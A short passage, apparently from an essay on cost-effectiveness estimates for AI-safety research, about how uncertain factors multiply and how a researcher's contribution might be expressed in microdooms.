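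Testing some of the factors can also create false confidence in the product. If success and adoption are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, and decisiveness by a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 16. Learning the exact values of success and adoption would only reduce this to a factor of 10. Funders who want results they can check may also move money towards agendas with clear milestones, even if other agendas would prevent more catastrophes.

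She can reduce the risk of misleading people by publishing her figure for decisiveness separately. Readers would then know that nobody has tested it and could use their own. In the short scenario, each of the ten extra researchers adds a 0.1% chance that developers will use a working method, which comes to 50 microdooms if decisiveness is 5% and 10 if it is 1%.
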